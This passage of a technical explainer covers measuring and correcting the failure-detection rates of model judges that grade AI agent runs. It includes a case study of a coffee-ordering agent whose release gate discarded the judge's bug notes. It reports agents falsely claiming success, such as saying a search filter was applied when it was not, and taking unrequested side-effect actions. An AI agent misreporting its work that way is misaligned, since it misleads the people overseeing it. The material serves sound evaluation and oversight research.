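Solving for π gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

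π = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1).

A developer who knows a judge's recall but not its specificity can't tell from its flags how many runs are defective. Suppose a judge with a recall of 20% flags 10% of runs. If its specificity is 100%, every flag is a real defect, and 0.10/0.20, or 50%, of runs are defective. If its specificity is 95%, the estimate is (0.10 − 0.05)/(0.20 − 0.05), or 33%. At a specificity of 90%, false alarms alone would account for all the flags, and the estimate is zero.

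Zhang and colleagues calculate similar figures for their ordering agent but treat them only as illustrations. They had not measured specificity, and they measured recall as a share of recurring patterns but the apparent rate as a share of conversations. The formula requires all three to be in the same unit.

The correction also fails when the judge flags nothing. The apparent rate is then zero, so the corrected rate is zero if specificity is 100% and negative if it is lower. Zhang and colleagues conclude from the ordering agent's batch, which had 23 defects and no flags, that a judge that flags nothing can't put any limit on the true rate. That is right if the judge's recall may be zero. But if a separate test had shown a recall of 20% on the same kind of traffic, 100 runs without a flag would limit prevalence to at most about 15%, by the formula 3/(rn), where r is recall and n is the number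 of runs.

### Net detection rate

The denominator of the correction, recall + specificity − 1, is the *net detection rate*. It equals the share of defective runs the judge flags minus the share of sound runs it flags (the false alarm rate, or 1 − specificity). A perfect judge scores 1. A judge that flags 30% of all runs at random has a recall of 30% and a specificity of 70%, so it scores 0. Statisticians call this measure Youden's J. Luo and Gao use it as their main measure of a judge, and Meta's first audit with it found that a judge panel in use for over a year scored about zero on failures of the agent's own ability.

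Unlike precision, the net detection rate doesn't automatically change with prevalence. It also determines how much of a real improvement shows up in the share of runs the judge flags. The café's judge from the earlier table has a recall of 30% and a specificity of 95%, so its net detection rate is 0.25. If the true defect rate falls from 10% to 6%, the share of runs it flags falls only from 7.5% to 6.5%.

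To recover the true change, the correction divides by 0.25, which also multiplies the random error by four. In general, for a judge with known error rates,

variance of corrected rate = variance of apparent rate / (net detection rate)².

Halving the net detection rate therefore quadruples the variance. If the café's judge grades 1,000 runs and its error rates are known exactly, the corrected defect rate is about as precise as an estimate from 81 human labels.

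Net detection rate gives equal weight to recall and specificity, but they may not be equally important to the café. A judge with 90% recall and 35% specificity also has a net detection rate of 0.25. It catches most defects but flags nearly two-thirds of sound runs, so the café would need to know both rates to choose between the two judges.

The error rates must also apply to the runs being corrected. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compares two models' answers to multiple-choice biology questions. One judge had a net detection rate of 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on those from Gemma 3. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen, but when Fiedler applied one shared set of error rates to both models, the corrected scores put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The uncorrected scores also put Gemma behind, but by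 much less.

A café takes the same risk if it measures its judge on one version of the agent and uses the result to correct the defect rate of the next version. Fiedler recommends measuring the net detection rate separately for each model and reporting the difference between the two rates, with an interval. A small difference does not guarantee that a shared correction is reliable. On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judges' error rates did not clearly differ between them, yet the shared correction still produced a clear winner.

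### Intervals that count the judge's uncertainty

In practice, the judge's error rates are estimates from a limited set of human labels. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give an interval that includes this uncertainty. They treat correct answers as the positive class. With defects as the positive class instead, their variance is

[a(1 − a)/n + π² × r(1 − r)/m₁ + (1 − π)² × s(1 − s)/m₀] / (r + s − 1)².

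Here a is the apparent rate among n judged runs, and r and s are the judge's recall and specificity, estimated from m₁ defective and m₀ sound runs with human labels. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, after small additions to the counts that make it more reliable in small samples. In simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 human labels, the interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while an interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

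The café can also use the formula to decide how many labels of each kind to collect. When defects are rare, π² is tiny and the specificity term dominates, because a small error in the false alarm rate affects so many sound runs. For the café's judge, the best split is about four labelled sound runs for each defective one. That split is only for correcting prevalence. To measure recall, the café needs as many defective runs as it can find.

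Lee and colleagues also give a condition for when the judge is worth using, since the same human labels could estimate the defect rate directly. If recall and specificity are equal, the condition implies that both must be at least 85% when half of the runs are defective, and at least about 96% when 5% are, even with unlimited judged runs. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot answers, was good enough to beat human labels alone, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier set of questions.

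Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, show that another method uses the same labels better. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from the human defect rate in the labelled sample and adjusts it by the judge's results:

estimate = human rate in labelled runs + λ × (judge's rate in unlabelled runs − judge's rate in labelled runs).

If the judge flags a larger share of the labelled runs than of the unlabelled ones, the labelled sample probably has unusually many defects, and the formula lowers the estimate. The weight λ depends on how closely the judge's flags follow the human labels. If the flags are unrelated to the labels, λ is near zero and the human estimate barely changes. In the same case, the Rogan–Gladen correction would divide by a number near zero.

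Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, the version with the best λ has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen whenever the judge is imperfect but better than chance. They also compared the methods on Chatbot Arena, with human labels for 10% of the comparisons. The 90% intervals for one model's win rate averaged 0.27 to 0.30 wide. Those from Rogan–Gladen averaged 0.76 to 0.96, and an interval 0.96 wide is nearly useless because it covers almost every possible win rate.

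Prediction-powered inference is more precise, but Lee and colleagues point out that its basic form requires the labelled runs to have the same defect rate as the unlabelled ones. If the café adds extra defective runs to its labelled set to measure recall, the estimated defect rate will be biased. The Rogan–Gladen correction avoids this bias as long as the judge's error rates are the same in the labelled and unlabelled runs.

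Even the better method gains little precision from a weak judge. If the café has 500 random human labels and its judge grades 10,000 other runs, the judge's verdicts add about as much precision as 40 more human labels. If the café knew the judge's error rates exactly, those verdicts alone would give as much precision as about 810 human labels. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "Oracle Gap" for the kind of loss that comes from having to estimate the error rates.

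Feng and colleagues describe a test that developers can use to show that an agent's failure rate is below a set limit. The test calculates what share of runs the judge would flag if the agent's failure rate were exactly at the limit. It then lowers that figure to allow for chance and for uncertainty in the judge's error rates, and uses the result as the threshold. The agent passes only if the judge flags a smaller share of runs than the threshold.

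Suppose the café wants to show that fewer than 10% of runs are defective. If exactly 10% were defective, its judge would flag 7.5% of runs. But if recall and specificity are estimated from 50 defective and 450 sound runs, the agent passes only if the judge flags less than about 5.6%, barely above the 5% it would flag if there were no defects. The agent would need a true defect rate of around 2.4% to have an even chance of passing. With the same 500 human labels and no judge, a rate of about 7.8% would be enough. Feng and colleagues found the same pattern in tests on toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, where the judge-based test beat human labels alone only when the judge was good. They caution that their approximations become less accurate when failures are rare.

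## How model judges grade agent runs, and how many failures they catch

How many failures a model judge catches depends on its prompt, what it has to decide, and which model is used. The same judge can spot nearly every agent that got stuck in a loop but do little better than chance at spotting actions nobody asked for.

### One run through a judge

The simplest judge that Lù and colleagues tested calls a language model once. The prompt contains the user's goal and, for each step, the page address, the agent's action and its stated reason. It shows only the browser's final state, as a screenshot or as an *accessibility tree*, which is a text outline of the page's buttons, links and other elements. The judge has to rely on the agent's own account of everything that happened earlier.

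The judge then answers four questions. Did the agent achieve the goal? Did it take unnecessary actions that could have side effects? How efficient was it, on a four-point scale? Did it repeat actions without making progress? The judge writes its reasoning first, then puts each answer between fixed tags so a program can extract it.

For the café's agent, the judge's prompt would contain the conversation, the calls to the cart and payment tools, and the results. Like a human reviewer, the judge would also need the café's rules.

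The recorded verdict can contradict the judge's reasoning, and a developer who reads only the verdicts will miss the error. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which an agent had to find a mathematics paper and rename it "answer.html". The agent read 51 papers and renamed none. The judge checked the folder, found no file with that name and reasoned that the agent had failed, but the recorded verdict was a pass. Either the judge ran out of room before giving its verdict, or the program extracted the wrong piece of text.

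A judge's verdict can also change when the same run is graded again. Wang and colleagues graded the same 100 phone runs three times. The verdict changed on six of them with GPT-5-mini as the judge and on four with Gemini 3 Flash. They also had the judge rate its confidence, but with every model they tried, the rating was "high" for at least 95% of runs, so it didn't help identify doubtful verdicts.

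A judge's accuracy also depends on which screenshots it sees. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, an agent created the requested folder and then moved to another screen. Judges that relied on the last screenshot wrongly failed the run. When the researchers gave their own judge up to 48 screenshots instead of only the last one, its accuracy rose by 2.4 to 7.0 percentage points, depending on the model. With the total number of pixels held constant, accuracy was three to four points lower with 192 tiny screenshots than with 48 larger ones.

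### Single calls, pipelines and judges with tools

A single call is cheap and easy to maintain, but the model has to work out what the task required, find the evidence and weigh it in one step. A *pipeline* divides this work among several calls. For example, one call lists the task's requirements, others look for evidence on each one, and a final call decides whether the agent succeeded.

Both designs normally work from the record of the run, which may not show whether the agent succeeded. For example, screenshots may show an agent's edits to a document but not whether it saved the file. A judge with tools can open the file to check. Shi and colleagues replay the agent's actions to recreate the final state of a computer or database, then let the judge inspect it. Their judge can also search the web to check an agent's factual answers.

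*VeriCUA* adds rules about what counts as evidence. Its judge first explores the application to learn, for example, where notes are stored, and then lists the requirements. For each unresolved requirement, it chooses a check, such as reading a file, querying a database or taking a new screenshot. The judge can use the agent's claim to have finished to decide where to look, but can't accept that claim alone as proof that a requirement was met. The system needs evidence from at least two separate checks to mark a requirement as unmet. If the evidence is inconclusive, it may decline to give a verdict.

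A judge can use tools to check the final state only if the developer preserves or recreates it, which is easier for a test database than for a real customer's bank account. The final state also doesn't show whether an order was confirmed, so the café's judge would still have to read the conversation.

### Inside the Universal Verifier

Rosset and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, built a pipeline called the Universal Verifier to grade agents that operate a web browser. A model first writes a *rubric*, a list of criteria with points for each, from the user's request, without seeing the run. In early versions, a single model call both wrote the criteria and scored the run against them, and the model tended to write criteria that the agent had already satisfied.

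Some early rubrics also included criteria that the task didn't ask for. One task was to find a live music event in Nashville and songs by its performers on Spotify. The old rubric also required ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those three criteria, and with the rest slightly reorganised, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

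The verifier then rates each screenshot's relevance to each criterion and keeps the few most relevant ones per criterion. This way, a price that appeared briefly in the middle of a long run can still be included in the model call where it is relevant. Further calls extract the evidence from the chosen screenshots and check whether the rubric's assumptions were true.

The verifier scores each run twice, first using only the agent's actions and text, then adding the screenshots, which override the agent's claims when the two conflict. In one run, the agent reported that an image-captioning model had improved on a standard score by 6.2%. The verifier caught the mistake because the page the agent had visited gave the figure as 2.8%.

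The process score is the share of available points that the agent earned:

process score = points earned on applicable criteria / points available on applicable criteria.

Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. One user asked for the cost of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight from Singapore to Langkawi, or to be told if there were no flights. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for checking whether direct flights existed, and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price. It scored 10/13, or 77%, just below the 80% the researchers required for a sound process. If there had been no direct flights, the verifier would have dropped the last criterion and the agent would have scored 9/9.

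The verifier is also meant not to penalise the same mistake twice. In another task, the agent had to find the member with the longest surname across two boy bands and report his net worth. It lost points for choosing Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick, but kept the points for reporting Timberlake's net worth.

A rubric based on the request can't cover everything an agent might do without being asked, so a separate model call checks for side effects, such as adding a product to the cart when the user only wanted to compare delivery times. The verifier then decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and lists the failures it found with the step at which each occurred. Grading a typical run with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls.

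### The first large test on web agents

Lù and colleagues tested 12 judges, which followed three approaches, on their collection of 1,302 labelled web runs, using 1,106 of them for the final scores. The first approach was the single-call judge described above, in several versions with different models and inputs. The second approach, AER, read the agent's thoughts and actions with a screenshot or description of the final page. The third, NNetNav, read a summary of how the pages changed and rated the run from 1 to 5, where 4 or more counted as success.

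They compared these judges with the official checks for each set of tasks. Those checks are programs with rules written for each task, such as the exact answer the agent must return.

The published precision and recall are for successes, so the last column of this table converts them into the share of failed runs that each method caught. About 295 of the test runs (26.7%) succeeded, based on each agent's published success rate.

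| Method | Precision for successes | Recall for successes | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 96% |
| Single call, GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 87% |
| Single call, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% | 87% |
| AER with a description of the final page | 67.7% | 71.9% | 88% |
| Single call, GPT-4o mini | 61.5% | 86.1% | 80% |
| NNetNav | 52.5% | 82.4% | 73% |

The single-call judges in the table received the accessibility tree. For the GPT-4o judge, the conversion is

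1 − 0.831 × (0.302/0.698) × (0.267/0.733) ≈ 0.87.

No judge exceeded 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs that each one passed had failed. There were nearly three failures for every success, so even when a judge caught 87% of the failures, the 13% it missed were enough to make up 30% of the runs it passed.

The official rules caught more failures than any model judge, but they also marked 44% of the successful runs as failures. One task was to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepted only the words "Acadia National Park", so it failed an agent that gave the correct answer in a full sentence. The net detection rate, which accounts for both missed failures and successful runs marked as failures, was about 0.70 for the GPT-4o judge and 0.52 for the rules.

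These errors can change which agent looks better. On the WebArena tasks, the specialists found that the GPT-4o agent succeeded more often than the Qwen2.5-VL agent, by 42% to 33%. The rules put Qwen ahead, by about 30% to 26%, and so did the GPT-4o judge, by 53% to 50%.

The specialists may have labelled some failed runs as successes. An expert working with Rosset and colleagues reread 30 of the runs labelled successful and considered 8 of them failures. One task was to open the item pictured with a desktop screenshot, but the agent opened one with a phone screenshot. The 30 runs came from a selected group, and the expert used different guidelines, so the same share may not apply to all the labelled successes. If it did, and the GPT-4o judge passed these failures at the same rate as other labelled successes, the judge would have caught about 81% of failures instead of 87%.

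The judges were much worse at finding side effects. For side effects, Lù and colleagues treat the defect as the positive class, so precision and recall mean what they usually do in this reference. Given the accessibility tree, GPT-4o mini had a recall of 70.8% and a precision of 7.2%. About 72 of the 1,106 runs (6.5%) had side effects. To catch 51 of them, the judge flagged about 700 runs, nearly two-thirds of the total. Flagging that many at random would have caught about 46.

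GPT-4o caught 92% of the side effects, but with a precision below 8%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given a screenshot, caught 44% with a precision of 14%. GPT-4o was much better at detecting repetition, finding 97% of the runs in which the agent repeated itself, with a precision of 80%. Repetition is visible in the list of actions, but to detect a side effect the judge needs information about what the user would have wanted and what an action changed, which the final page may not show.

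### What newer judges catch

The judges in that test used models from 2024 and early 2025. The results below come from studies published in 2026, some of which include older judges for comparison. All the figures measure how well judges detect failures.

| Judge | Runs | Failures caught | Successes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 (Rosset and colleagues) | 140 web runs labelled in-house | 99% | 68% |
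| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 106 web runs labelled by contractors | 92% | 69% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | the same 140 / 106 runs | 78% / 60% | 67% / 88% |
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | the same 140 / 106 runs | 55% / 40% | 76% / 88% |
| Single call, Gemini 3 Flash (Wang and colleagues) | 931 phone runs | 85% | 96% |
| Judge with tools, GPT-5-mini (Shi and colleagues) | 38 spreadsheet runs | 91% | 75% |
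| Judge with tools, GPT-5-mini | 129 file-management runs | 62% | 75% |
| Judge with tools, Gemini 3 Flash (*VeriCUA*) | desktop tasks from OSWorld | 86% | 71% |

The rows are not a ranking, because the tasks, agents and labelling rules differ.

The first rows correspond to the main claim of Rosset and colleagues, that the Universal Verifier has a false positive rate near zero, compared with at least 45% for WebVoyager's judge and at least 22% for WebJudge. A false positive here is a failed run that the judge passes. WebJudge extracts the main points of a task, scores each screenshot for relevance and bases its decision on the most relevant ones.

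The 99% is probably optimistic. The researchers revised the verifier over 32 rounds, measuring its agreement with human labels as they went, and used the same 140 runs for their design experiments. The published rates imply that only about 59 of those runs were failures. By the 3/n rule, even a judge that missed none of them could have a true miss rate of up to about 5%. The 92% comes from runs by an agent on a different set of tasks, but the contractors gave their final labels after seeing the verifier's output.

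The Universal Verifier also rejects nearly a third of successful runs. If it graded 1,000 runs by the café's agent, 100 of them failures, with the same error rates as on the 140 runs, it would catch 99 failures and raise about 290 false alarms. Only about a quarter of its flags would be right. That may be acceptable for choosing training examples, where a developer can discard good runs, but it creates a lot of extra work for a reviewer who has to read every flag.

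Rosset and colleagues attribute the verifier's advantage to its design rather than its newer model. To test this, they also ran the two older judges on GPT-5.2. With GPT-5.2, WebJudge caught 93% of failures on the 140 runs but recognised only 43% of successes, compared with 68% for the Universal Verifier. So with the same model, the design mostly reduced false alarms. The model also matters a great deal. When GPT-4o both wrote and scored the rubric, the Universal Verifier passed 36% of failed runs, not far below the 45% for WebVoyager's judge with GPT-4o.

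The phone study found less benefit from elaborate designs. Wang and colleagues combined six judging methods with five models to make 30 judges. The judges' accuracy ranged from 76% to 91%, and the most accurate one used a single model call with up to 48 screenshots and short instructions. None of the more elaborate methods was significantly more accurate than this simple one with any of the models. On GPT-5-mini, WebJudge was about three percentage points less accurate than the simple method and used 20 times as many tokens.

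This shows that a pipeline can cost more without being more accurate. It does not contradict the Universal Verifier's results, because the phone study did not include that verifier. When Wang and colleagues set aside the two weakest methods, the choice of model explained about half of the differences in accuracy, and the choice of method explained about a tenth.

Accuracy also hides large differences in how many failures the judges miss. The published figures imply that the 30 judges caught between 60% and 94% of failures. The judge that caught 94% recognised only 64% of successes, while the one that caught 60% recognised 98%.

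A developer can choose a point between these extremes by combining judges. With all six methods using GPT-5-mini, accepting a run if at least three methods rated it a success caught about 88% of failures and recognised 93% of successes. Requiring five votes caught about 96% of failures but recognised only 67% of successes.

### What tools add

Shi and colleagues compared judges with and without tools on 516 runs involving web research, files, databases and office software. Their main measure is F1, which combines precision and recall in identifying successful runs. Tools raised the average F1 of GPT-5-mini from 59 to 72 and that of DeepSeek-V3.2 from 64 to 77. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75 without tools, so a stronger judge without tools can do about as well as a weaker one with them.

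F1 here measures how well a judge identifies successes, so it can rise without the judge catching more failures. On presentations, GPT-5-mini's F1 rose by 31 points, but the share of failures it caught fell from 86% to 84%. Nearly all the gain came from recognising successes it had previously rejected. On spreadsheets, the share of failures it caught rose from 63% to 91%. For DeepSeek on in-depth web research, that share fell from 79% to 64%.

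A judge with access to the right evidence can still draw the wrong conclusion from it. In most task categories, the DeepSeek judge erred mainly by misreading what a tool returned or by reasoning badly from correct evidence. Failing to call a tool was usually a much smaller problem. In one example, an agent had to move all files with duplicate content into a new folder, but it left one copy of each behind. The judge found the remaining copies and considered the correct reading of the instruction, but passed the run because it thought the agent's interpretation was "defensible and consistent".

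*VeriCUA* reports a clearer gain in failures caught. On OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, its judge caught 86% of failures, compared with 72% for a single call to the same model and 74% for a model-written program that checked the final state. As with the phone tasks, the 86% may include some undecided runs, which made up 22% of all runs on OSWorld. On the runs it decided, the judge was right 89% of the time.

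The reference labels in that comparison came from the official checking programs, not from people. If those programs reject valid solutions, as the web rules did, a judge's correct decision to pass such a solution is counted as a false positive.

### Why judges approve failed runs

Many judges pass too many failed runs. Lù and colleagues' GPT-4o judge graded 32% of the Qwen agent's runs as successful, while the specialists graded 22% as successful. The researchers read a selection of the judge's mistakes and found that it often relied on the agent's own account of what had happened.

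In one run, the user wanted the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had chosen the right one, and the judge agreed. In another, the agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded. The judge repeated this claim in its own reasoning. In a third, the agent was supposed to buy a box of cereal but only added it to the cart, and the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

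The record of a run is a poor source for checking an agent's claims if the agent wrote most of it. A confident agent also gives the judge an argument for passing the run. The judge has to notice that evidence is missing, which is harder than noticing a contradiction in the record.

One remedy is to decide what counts as success before reading the agent's account. The Universal Verifier does this by writing its rubric from the request alone. Rosset and colleagues credit better rubrics with about half of the verifier's gain in agreement with human labels (Cohen's kappa) during development. That estimate comes from their history of changes and includes several other rubric fixes. They did not run a controlled test of writing the rubric from the request alone.

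A model that writes criteria in advance may lack information about how the application works, so it might require a confirmation page that the application never shows. *VeriCUA* therefore lets its judge inspect the application or the recording first, but every mandatory requirement must follow from the user's instruction. The inspection gives the judge useful information but risks exposing it to the agent's account of the run. To limit that risk, *VeriCUA* doesn't accept an agent's claim as proof of success.

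Wang and colleagues examined runs that at least four of five existing methods judged wrongly. With Qwen2.5-VL as the model, there were 78 such runs, and the judges were too lenient in most but not all of them, passing a failure in 71. Often the agent had completed only part of the task or ignored a condition. For example, an agent asked for the nearest parking lot opened one of the search results, and the judges accepted it without checking that it was the nearest.

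With GPT-5-mini there were 48 such runs, and 30 of them were successes that the judges had rejected. Switching to a newer model can also make a lenient judge strict, as happened when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4o in WebVoyager's judge. Telling a judge that is already strict to "be sceptical" may cause more false alarms and catch few extra failures.

Wang and colleagues tested whether judges are more lenient towards agents built on models from their own family, and found no consistent leniency across methods. The Qwen judges were harsher on the Qwen agent's failures than on those of other agents, after allowing for how hard each agent's failures were to detect. Their simple judge with GPT-5-mini seemed more lenient towards the GPT-5-mini agent, but that result rests on only 56 failed runs.

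### From failed runs to individual defects

All the failure rates so far are for yes-or-no verdicts on whole runs. To fix an agent, a developer needs to know what went wrong and where, and judges have done far worse at identifying this.

Deshpande and colleagues tested this in May 2025 with the 148 runs and 841 labelled errors described earlier. The model had to read the full record of each run and report every error's type and location. Some were reasoning errors, such as inventing a tool's output. Others were planning errors, such as drifting from the goal, or technical faults, such as a service rejecting further requests.

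Some of the errors are easy to miss because the agent's text looks sensible. In one run, the agent said it would hand a task to a search agent, but the code it wrote only printed the task. In the same collection, an agent printed a tool's entire output although its instructions set a limit of 500 characters.

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a joint score of 11%. A model gets joint credit for an error only if it identifies both the type and the location correctly. A judge that describes an error well but places it one step late gets no joint credit, and neither does one that calls a planning error a reasoning error. The 11% therefore doesn't measure the share of errors the model noticed. It is also weak evidence about current models, which are much stronger than those of spring 2025.

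The task was harder because some records were longer than the models could take in at once and listing the errors required a long answer. Models did better when they reasoned longer before answering.

People also find this kind of labelling difficult. In the study of failed runs mentioned earlier, two annotators looking for the agent's mistake gave exactly the same answer on only half of the runs, so part of any judge's shortfall may reflect uncertain labels. The Universal Verifier lists failures and their locations, but Rosset and colleagues compared only its overall verdicts and scores with human labels, so the accuracy of that list is unknown.

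Even with perfect labels, recall would usually be higher for failed runs than for individual defects. To flag a run, a judge needs to find only one thing wrong with it. If a run has k defects and the judge finds each one independently with probability q, the chance that it finds at least one is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

If a run has six defects, about the average in the collection of Deshpande and colleagues, and a judge has an independent 30% chance of finding each, it will flag the run 88% of the time but miss 70% of the defects on average. The chances are not actually independent, because one gap in the judge's instructions can hide several defects, so the difference between the share of runs flagged and the share of defects found would be smaller than this calculation suggests.

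A failed run also tends to leave a visible sign at the end, such as a missing file, an unpaid cart or no answer from the agent. The judge can compare the result with the request and return the right verdict without knowing what caused the failure. A misquoted price or an unconfirmed order in an otherwise successful run leaves no such sign, so the judge has to check each step against rules that may appear only once in a long prompt. The low precision for side effects shows that the judge may flag many sound runs in the process.

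This difference affects how a developer can use the flags. Suppose the café's judge flags only the agent's failure to complete an order. If the developer fixes that, the same judge may pass the next version's run even though the agent still gets a price wrong and forgets an allergy.

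## Why one deployed judge missed most defects

Whether developers hear about a defect also depends on what happens to the judge's findings. Zhang and colleagues found that the judge for their company's food-ordering agent often wrote notes about suspected bugs, but the check that approved releases never read them.

### The agent, the judge and the release gate

The agent takes orders for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. It searches the menu, changes the cart, answers product questions and applies dietary restrictions. It should place an order only after the customer explicitly confirms it. The study used a Singapore coffee brand whose customers write in English, Mandarin or a mix of the two.

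A program generated the conversations without real customers. For each one, it picked a language, a length of five to nine customer messages, and one of 34 kinds of scenario, such as asking for "the usual", ordering for a large group or cancelling. A model judge then gave each conversation a pass or fail on intent, *brand voice* (the tone the company wants) and personalization. It gave a reason for each score and could add a note about a suspected bug.

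A separate *release gate* passed or failed each conversation, and a failure could block a release. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned no response or broke a hard-coded rule about a turn. It did not use the judge's scores, however low they were. Those scores went into a log, and problems that recurred there became regression tests.

For the reference labels, an analyst read every conversation in full, including the tool calls, and recorded a pattern whenever the same behaviour recurred.

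### What the gate caught

The gate caught two of nine recurring patterns (22%) in one batch and none of 23 defects in another. Both samples are small, so the 95% intervals for recall are wide, at 6% to 55% for the first batch and 0% to 14% for the second.

These two results probably measure different things. The first batch covers conversations 166 to 196 and the second covers 166 to 265, so the first appears to be part of the second. If so, a gate that failed no conversation in the second batch also failed none in the first, and the two patterns caught there may have come from the log of low scores. The 22% would then describe the judge together with its log, and the 0% only the gate.

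The interval around 0% also overstates the uncertainty. The gate can fail a conversation over a defect such as a wrong price or an ignored allergy only if someone has written a rule for it. Without a rule, the gate's recall on such defects is exactly zero, even with a perfect judge.

A third batch, run after the developers fixed some of these problems, produced 147 suspected issues. One reviewer examined each kind of scenario, and a sceptic then tried to refute every finding. The sceptic confirmed 85 issues and refuted 22. Most of the confirmed issues were serious, and several were old defects that had returned. Zhang and colleagues call this review "human-in-the-loop" and say the sceptic was "prompted", so language models may have done some of the reading.

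### Noticing a defect and reporting it

A judge can notice a defect that never reaches the final verdict:

share of defects reported = share noticed × share of noticed defects that reach the verdict.

For the ordering agent, the last factor was zero. In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a suspected-bug note on 125 (57%), and the gate failed none of them. In an earlier set of 381, the gate failed 121 conversations, all because the agent had returned no response. The judge wrote notes on 144 conversations in which the agent did respond, and all 144 passed.

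The judge's scores were little help in finding the problem. A keyword search classed 114 of the 125 notes as describing a problem with order confirmation or the cart, and the judge scored 113 of those under brand voice. The rubric had no criterion that fit them better. Of the 30 patterns that reviewers found across the three batches, 15 concerned tracking the state of the order, obeying limits such as the confirmation rule, recovering from a problem, or safety. The rubric had no separate criterion for any of these. A developer who read only the scores might have rewritten the agent's greetings and left the confirmation problem unfixed.

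Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detected the defects but the system discarded its notes. There is good evidence that the system discarded the notes, but not that the judge often detected defects, because the researchers counted the notes without matching them to confirmed defects. Some notes may be false alarms. Two annotators labelled a sample of the agent's conversations, and at least one of them found a defect in only 20%. If the 220 conversations had the same defect rate, about 44 would be defective, and at least 81 of the 125 notes would concern conversations in which the annotators would have found no defect. The annotators may have missed defects, and the two sets of conversations may differ, but the number of notes alone doesn't show how often the judge detected defects.

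An experiment by Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, shows how misleading such counts can be. Mohammadi scripted correct runs of a refund agent and made copies with one fault each. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that was given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the correct originals just as often. Its apparent recall was just the rate at which it flagged any run in those scenarios. The ordering agent's developers would also need to know how often their judge writes notes on sound conversations to find out what it detects.

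### A dairy allergy and a confirmed order

In one generated scenario, the customer asks what is in the cart, then says they have just realised they are allergic to dairy and tells the agent to "go ahead and confirm anyway".

Suppose the cart holds a flat white. The agent lists it, the customer sends the message about the allergy, and the agent places the order and replies that it is confirmed. The list is accurate, the customer gave a clear yes, and the final reply is polite and true. To see the defect, a reader has to remember the flat white from the earlier turn, know that it contains milk, connect that with the allergy, and notice that the agent placed the order without mentioning the conflict.

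If the cart had held a black coffee, the same message and reply would have been fine. A judge that reads only the last exchange receives identical text in both cases, so even a very capable model can't tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues call this a *cross-turn* defect because it lies in the relation between the cart, the allergy and the order.

The case is debatable because "anyway" may mean that the customer accepted the risk. Zhang and colleagues think the only safe response is to check the cart for dairy before acting on the confirmation. The judge classified this kind of scenario under brand voice.

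Zhang and colleagues don't make clear how much of each conversation the judge read. They describe it in one place as scoring the transcript and in another as scoring the final response. Its many notes about confirmation suggest that it saw more than one message. If it read the whole conversation, limited input can't explain its misses, and the missing criteria and the disconnected gate matter more.

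### From a single reply to a whole session

Zhang and colleagues sort defects by how much of the conversation a reader needs, and rate how often the judge catches each kind.

| Defect | Needed to recognise it | Caught by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Invented statistic | One reply | Medium |
| Reply in the wrong language | One reply | Medium |
| Wrong price or total | One reply and the cart data | Low |
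| Item in the cart that nobody ordered | Several turns | Low |
| Order placed without a clear yes, or not placed after one | Several turns | Very low |
| Agent keeps trying to hand over to staff after "never mind" | Whole session | Almost none |
| "Confirm my order" linked to the wrong proposal | Whole session | Almost none |

The last kind can arise when a customer asks for the total for a flat white, asks two questions about caffeine and strength, and then tells the agent to confirm the order. Both the agent and anyone checking it have to keep track of which proposal the customer means.

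The sorting seems workable, since the two annotators agreed on whether a defect was single-turn or cross-turn for all eight defects that both had found. Seven of the eight were cross-turn. The ratings in the last column are weaker evidence because they are given without counts. The "very low" rating for confirmation defects also seems inconsistent with the 105 notes that the keyword search linked to confirmation and similar rules. The column may describe what the system reported more than what the judge detected.

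### How far the result reaches

The result of 0 out of 23 depends on one analyst's review. Zhang and colleagues also describe the 23 as defects confirmed "in the ledger", and elsewhere describe the ledger as the judge's automatic log. If the 23 came from that log, the judge had already given each of them a low score. The batch would then show that the gate did not act on those scores, but it could not show which defects the judge missed.

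The study covers one agent, one brand and one judge. Its generated conversations also contain more dietary restrictions, conflicts and cancellations than ordinary traffic, and these tend to produce cross-turn defects. With real customers, a larger share of defects would probably be visible in a single reply, and the judge would do better. The gate would do better only if a larger share of the defects broke one of its rules.

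### Tests of the proposed repairs

Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing criteria, which could then trigger a gate failure, and showing the judge how the cart and other records change between turns. They tested neither repair, but they predict that new criteria alone would correct the labels without finding many more cross-turn defects. No published study appears to have repeated their experiment with the repairs, but several have tested parts of the repairs on other agents.

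New criteria don't guarantee correct labels. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on finding the flawed conversation in a pair and naming the flaw from seven types. The weakest model named "evasion" about 42 percentage points more often than it occurred, much as the ordering agent's judge overused "brand voice". The strongest model stayed within two points of the true share for every type.

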